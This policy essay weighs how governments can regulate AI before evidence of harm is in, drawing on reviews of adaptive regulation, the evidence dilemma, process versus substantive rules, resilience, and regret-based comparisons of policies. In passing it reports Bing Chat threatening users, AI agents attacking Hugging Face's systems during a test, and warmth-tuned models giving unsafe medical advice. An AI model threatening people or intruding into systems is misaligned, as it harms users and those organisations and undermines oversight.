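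Reviews on fixed dates are the most common device for adjusting rules, and perhaps the easiest to neglect. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. In California, from 2027, a state department must recommend updates every year to the definitions in the transparency act, but only the legislature can adopt them. American experience suggests that many such reviews will achieve little.

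### How rarely American rules were designed to adapt

Every US president from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton told federal agencies to review their existing rules. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for programmes that had reviewed their rules and learned from doing so. To count as planned adaptation, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and systematically gather new evidence for that review.

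McCray and colleagues collected 32 initiatives, mostly concerning health, safety and the environment. More than half failed the initial screening, either because the researchers could not confirm that anyone had carried them out or because they did not substantively change any rules. Six of those that failed were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Another was the aviation regulator's plan to ask the public which three of its rules were the worst.

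A few of the remaining programmes changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects, while several others collected that evidence but left their rules as they were. The road safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule.

Only five of the initiatives (16%) qualified. They covered air quality, aircraft safety, drug safety, and the nutritional needs of people and animals. McCray and colleagues were searching for programmes that revised rules, so the share among all American regulatory programmes is probably lower, although they thought further research might find more examples. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a 2016 conference at which specialists discussed applying the idea to driverless cars and synthetic biology.

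The air quality programme is the most developed of the five. Congress added its five-year reviews at the last minute in 1977. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside scientists checks the summary. Policy officials consider whether to change the standard only after that check. This separation makes it harder for officials to adjust the science to fit a decision they have already made.

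The reviews changed which airborne particles the agency regulated, as well as how strictly. It first measured all suspended particles, because people were worried about visible smoke. Research then linked illness more closely to small particles, so the agency concentrated on those under 10 micrometres across, and later on those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that controlling particles accounts for roughly two thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation.

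Even in this programme, the agency repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued. The 1990 ozone duties also could not adjust when the agency revised the standard they were based on.

The particle reviews worked partly because Congress paid for research to inform them, giving the agency considerably more money than it had requested. The National Academy of Sciences guided a ten-year programme aimed at the largest gaps in knowledge. A comparable AI law would fund independent tests of the abilities that its thresholds are supposed to indicate, and schedule the results to arrive before each review. At current rates of progress, five years between reviews would be far too long. If the time horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 380-fold in that time.

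## Deciding what to do before the evidence is in

Even a government with good indicators and adjustable laws has to make some decisions before anyone knows how much harm AI will do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Acting too early may entrench an ineffective or harmful rule, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Unlike the Collingridge dilemma, this one would remain even if AI never became harder to control, because people could still get hurt while the government waited.

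In July 2026, a 40-member panel described much the same problem in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. As The Indian Express reported, the panel warned that governments that wait for scientific certainty may respond only after serious harm has occurred. It also called the institutions that should provide independent assessments "embryonic". UNRIC's *AI explained*, a summary from a UN information centre, makes the slightly different point that the technology may have moved on by the time researchers have enough evidence. If so, a government could wait and still not get the evidence it wanted, because a careful study of last year's models may not settle a question about this year's.

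At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). This was his own political conclusion. Acting early and waiting both carry risks, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations. The two assessments are less independent than they look, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other.

Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to information that AI companies have but outsiders lack. They cite a study in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. More research may gradually produce better tests, but a government could wait ten years and still not have the information that companies keep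 private. An earlier edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), suggested that early-warning systems might reduce the dilemma, though these only help with dangers that somebody has thought to measure.

### Which needs cannot wait

Governments cannot act early on every possible need, so they have to decide which ones to leave until later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at Forethought, propose a way to do this. They are responding to the view that making superintelligent AI safe is the only problem worth working on now. On that view, no other policy will matter if people lose control of such an AI, and if they keep control, they can ask it to solve everything else.

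MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left for later AI to solve. If AI will soon discover drugs far faster than people can, human researchers searching for them today will achieve little beyond the next few years. But they argue that a problem cannot wait if it will arise before AI is good enough to help with it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. More powerful AI would not help later, because the group would control that too.

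Even a problem that arises late needs early work if the chance to deal with it will pass before then. States are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these may affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted almost 60 years. Negotiating treaties and training people both take years, and superintelligence might not speed up either very much.

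Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit from breaking them. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, since the first fifth is worth much more to a country than the last. Both could therefore gain by promising now to share, because a country that had already won would have no reason to make that promise.

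These tests are useful even to someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming, because they work just as well with "better evidence" in place of "better AI". The table applies them to some needs that AI may create, and the answers are rough judgements.

| Possible need | Will it arise before better evidence or help? | Will an opportunity close early? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to warn organisations that an AI agent has entered their systems | Yes, it arose in 2026 | No | No |
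| A public body to investigate AI accidents | Yes | Yes, because recruiting and training take years | No |
| International inspection of AI chips | Unclear | Yes, because a country far ahead has less reason to agree | The treaty perhaps, the preparation no |
| Income support for mass unemployment | Perhaps not, because job figures may give some warning | Partly, because tax and benefit systems change slowly | The spending yes, the design no |
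| Rules for nanotechnology that AI may invent | Probably not | Not obviously | Mostly |

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree about the last row, although they would like a few people to develop expertise in nanotechnology anyway.

The main objection to acting early is that mistakes last as long as successes. A space treaty that survives for 60 years also preserves its errors for that long. American limits on encryption exports caused weaknesses in technical standards that remained long after the government had dropped most of the limits. A government can reduce this danger by choosing early measures it can reverse, such as training inspectors or passing a law that expires. This doesn't work for treaties and other precedents, which are valuable because they are hard to undo, so an early treaty needs a better forecast than an early training programme does.

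The tests also depend on a guess about when help will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could produce a century of technological progress within a few years, which would leave little time between crises. Someone who expects the same changes over fifty years can reasonably change several answers in the table from "no" to "yes".

### Whether to demand evidence first

Many researchers and politicians want strong evidence of a danger before governments pass strict AI rules. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. This is reasonable because a strict rule takes political support and enforcement staff, so a rule aimed at the wrong danger leaves less of both for addressing the right one.

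Supporters of this approach want governments to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a criminal can find the instructions an AI model would give in a library, restricting the model achieves little. Supporters also want governments to help produce evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before a model's release, collecting reports of accidents and protecting outside researchers. Researchers who test whether a model's safeguards can be broken often violate the company's terms of service, and may lose access to the model or face legal action. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection for this kind of research.

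Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Subtle harms are harder to measure than obvious ones, so researchers study them less. Unprecedented harms leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before the one that killed its crew, and that record helped engineers disregard warnings.

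Casper and colleagues also point to the history of industries that called for more research in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and members of Congress used similar language in 2024 against California's bill SB 1047. The resemblance is striking but proves little about AI, because people also ask for evidence when there is no danger, as physicists rightly did when they defended the Large Hadron Collider. Casper and colleagues make a stronger point about the 2024 article, which did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect.

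Their most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a good reason to require a label, which gives people information they lack.

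Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, incident reports, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they compared fully required outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues add that companies have a reason not to write dangers down unless they are required to. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design fault could later be used in a lawsuit against the company. Some evidence is therefore never created, so waiting will not uncover it.

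The two sides agree on more than the titles of their articles suggest. Rishi Bommasani is listed first on both the 2024 article and the later California report on AI policy, which also discusses the evidence dilemma. In that report, he and his colleagues recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection and outside checks, which are all process rules. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much evidence should be required for a restriction such as blocking a model's release.

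Process rules have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration practically negligible compared with the risks. That is plausible for filling in a form, but less so for an outside assessment that takes months. The documents these rules require are useless if the regulator has nobody to read them. Some evidence will also come too late however hard a government tries to get it. For example, Active Site's laboratory trial could not establish what newer models could do.

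### Resilience whatever happens

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would put less effort into predicting AI and more into limiting the damage from whatever happens. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly even when the technology improves fast. They oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few developers, because a single leak or theft could defeat that policy and leave a society that had relied on it with few other defences. Stronger computer security, by contrast, helps whether or not attackers use AI.

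*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) describes a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The paper distinguishes risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, researchers may know that AI helps with certain hacking tasks without knowing how many more attacks will follow. In such cases, the guide suggests that governments reduce vulnerabilities, stop harm from spreading and preserve their ability to adapt.

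*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a practical way to decide what to do before the evidence is in. It separates measures that change which AI systems exist and who can use them from measures that reduce the harm those systems do, much as climate policy separates cutting emissions from building flood defences. The second kind, called adaptation, can help people avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects.

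A criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secret files. The company can make this harder by keeping its employees' contact details private, training staff to recognise such emails, and requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen. A similar list for break-ins by AI agents might include liability for whoever runs them, narrower access to important systems, backups, and a duty to warn victims.

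Adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took at least $4.6 million of computing, according to one estimate that Bernardi and colleagues cite. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Controls that are manageable with five developers become oppressive or useless with thousands. But Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement such controls, while Narayanan and Kapoor want it to replace many of them.

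The case for relying mainly on resilience is weaker if AI spreads quickly. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) doubts that it will spread slowly everywhere, because AI companies or their financial backers already own much of the software that society depends on and can deliver a new model to a very large number of people with an update. By 2010, a research result on predicting clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. The OECD figures reported by Régis and colleagues can be cited as evidence of either fast or slow adoption, since the share of firms using AI more than doubled from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, but about four in five firms still did not use it.

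Average adoption may be the wrong measure of danger. Criminals can start using a new model the day it comes out, whereas a hospital may need a year to approve it. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so the harm didn't depend on any customer adopting them.

Resilience works best against harms that are small enough to survive and frequent enough to learn from. Banks can study the first thousand cases of voice-cloning fraud and protect their other customers. Lessons learned from an engineered epidemic that killed millions of people would come too late. Resilience also still requires forecasts, because a government has to decide which shocks to prepare for. Britain's pandemic preparations before Covid-19, for example, were for influenza.

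Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for particular uses, along with insurance and other ways of compensating victims. This would suit harms such as a faulty AI tool rejecting good loan applicants. But uncertainty also makes it hard for insurers to set premiums, and the largest losses could exceed what any insurer can pay. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the full possible damage from American nuclear power stations. Insurance worked there only because Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 and promised public money for the part of the risk that nobody could price.

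### The case against speculation

Some critics object to planning for imagined technologies at all. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the best-known version of this argument in *If and Then* (2007), an essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that writers often begin with a possibility ("if people could ever do this") and end with a demand ("then society must decide now what to allow"). The reader then forgets that the possibility may never come true. Nordmann thought ethical concern was scarce, and that this habit wasted it on imaginary problems while real ones went unexamined.

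Planning for a disaster as if the AI system that might cause it were certain to exist overstates the risk. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of existing by 2035 and, if it exists, a 50% chance of causing a particular disaster. The chance that the system causes the disaster is then 5%, but a reader gripped by the story may plan as if it were 50%. An if-then commitment is safer in this respect because nobody has to take the drastic step until the condition is met.

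Critics now make similar complaints about speculation on AI. They say it repeats companies' marketing, distracts from current harms and treats technology as if it alone determined the future. Lazar accepts that some of this work deserves the criticism. He mentions early claims that AI-generated media alone would destroy democratic institutions, and older claims that the internet would inevitably trap people among others who agree with them. Both left out how people actually use technology.

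He still thinks anticipation is worthwhile where a technology is advancing rapidly, could spread soon after its invention, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He thinks AI meets all four conditions, though he concedes that the one about rapid spread is contentious. The last condition may be the most important difference from nanotechnology, because AI developers can design a system to refuse certain requests, whereas an ethicist could do little to change how a nanoparticle behaves.

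To avoid bad speculation, Lazar recommends staying within a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know about present AI systems and institutions. Within it, analysts should look for features that make a particular harm or benefit more likely, without claiming to know how everything will turn out. For example, a few large companies already control the main online platforms, and they may gain even more power if AI agents come to act for people there. That possibility is a reason to design alternatives now, though it depends on agents being used in this way.

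As evidence that this can work, Lazar says that biased algorithms have done less damage than one might have feared from the early research, because researchers warned about them in time. This may be true, but it is hard to confirm, because companies may have used such algorithms less than expected, or much of the damage may have gone unmeasured. It is similarly hard to tell how much damage the warnings about computer failures in 2000 prevented.

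Lazar also believes that AI able to transform every part of society is probably within the horizon, because it is likely to resemble today's systems and come from the same companies. He acknowledges that reasonable experts disagree. His defence sets a boundary for speculation, but drawing that boundary requires the kind of forecast that Nordmann distrusted. Lazar's most cautious method avoids some of this difficulty by starting from developers' stated aims. If a company says it intends to build a safe superintelligence, a government can reasonably ask today how voters would control it, even if the company never succeeds.

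Nordmann and Lazar are each partly right about the scarcity of attention. Lazar replies that work on future harms doesn't necessarily take attention from present ones, since public interest in one AI problem may increase interest in another. But parliamentary time and ministry lawyers are limited, so Nordmann's objection is stronger against a bill on future harms than against a research paper on them.

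### Comparing policies without agreed probabilities

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed robust decision making, a method for decisions in which people can't agree on the probabilities, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test a proposed policy in a very large number of possible futures, each with different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the policy does badly, revise it and test it again. A stress test with five scenarios works on the same principle, but the computer can find damaging combinations of assumptions that no scenario writer thought of.

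The aim is to find a policy that does acceptably well in many futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them. The book's main example was about economic growth and pollution over a century. In that example, a policy did well in a wide range of futures if it set near-term pollution targets and let governments relax them when costs rose too high.

One way to compare policies is by regret, which is a policy's loss in a given future minus the smallest loss that any available policy would have produced in that future. The loss includes the cost of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent. The figures below are invented. Each cell gives the loss, followed by the regret in brackets.

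| Policy | Slow AI progress | Continued progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 4 (4) | 4 (1) | 5 (0) | 4 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 6 (3) | 20 (15) | 15 |
| Prepare, and act on a trigger | 1 (1) | 3 (0) | 8 (3) | 3 |

Acting now burdens companies with unnecessary rules if progress is slow. Waiting does no harm in that case, but it is disastrous if progress is fast. Preparing does best if progress continues at its present rate, because the government can write its rules with more evidence and still finish in time. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should prepare, because that regret is 3 for preparing, 4 for acting now and 15 for waiting.

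This choice required no probabilities. Someone who has them can calculate the expected loss by multiplying the loss in each future by that future's probability and adding the results.

| Chance of slow, continued and fast progress | Act now | Wait | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 4.05 | 1.30 | 1.45 |
| One third each | 4.33 | 8.67 | 4.00 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 4.60 | 13.20 | 5.60 |

Waiting is best in the first row, and acting now is best in the last. Three advisers could therefore accept every number in the first table and still recommend three different policies because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. None of them need be careless about safety or hostile to business.

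Under the assumed losses, waiting is best only when the chance of slow progress is above about 88%, if continued and fast progress are equally likely. Acting now is best only when the chance of fast progress is above 40%, if slow and continued progress are equally likely. Many people who disagree about AI fall between these positions and should therefore agree to prepare.

That conclusion assumes that the trigger works. In the fast future, officials might miss it and suffer the same loss of 20 as if they had waited. If the chance of missing it is more than 1 in 12, preparing has an average loss above 9 and a regret above 4 in that future, and acting now has the smallest maximum regret. Someone who distrusts companies' test results may therefore favour early action even if they don't expect especially fast progress.

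Regret can also depend on policies that nobody intends to adopt. Suppose an adviser adds an immediate ban on advanced AI, with losses of 15, 10 and 2. Its largest regret is 15, so it is a poor choice. But it has the smallest loss in the fast future, so the regret of preparing there rises from 3 to 6. The largest regret of acting now is still 4, so it becomes the recommended policy, although none of its losses has changed. Critics of the method consider this a serious flaw. A government that uses the method should check whether its answer changes when it adds or removes options, and should also look at the losses themselves.

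The label "act now" covers very different policies. For a duty to register large models, the loss under slow progress might be 0.1 rather than 4, which would make registration worthwhile even for someone who thinks fast progress is very unlikely. A ban on training those models might have a loss of 40. Much of the argument between early action and evidence-based policy arises because people have different policies in mind when they fill in the first row.

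A minister could ask each adviser to complete the table separately for one specific policy, to find out where they disagree. If their estimates of the losses differ, a pilot scheme or a study of compliance costs may help. If their estimates of the probabilities differ, the advisers can agree on which test results would change their minds.
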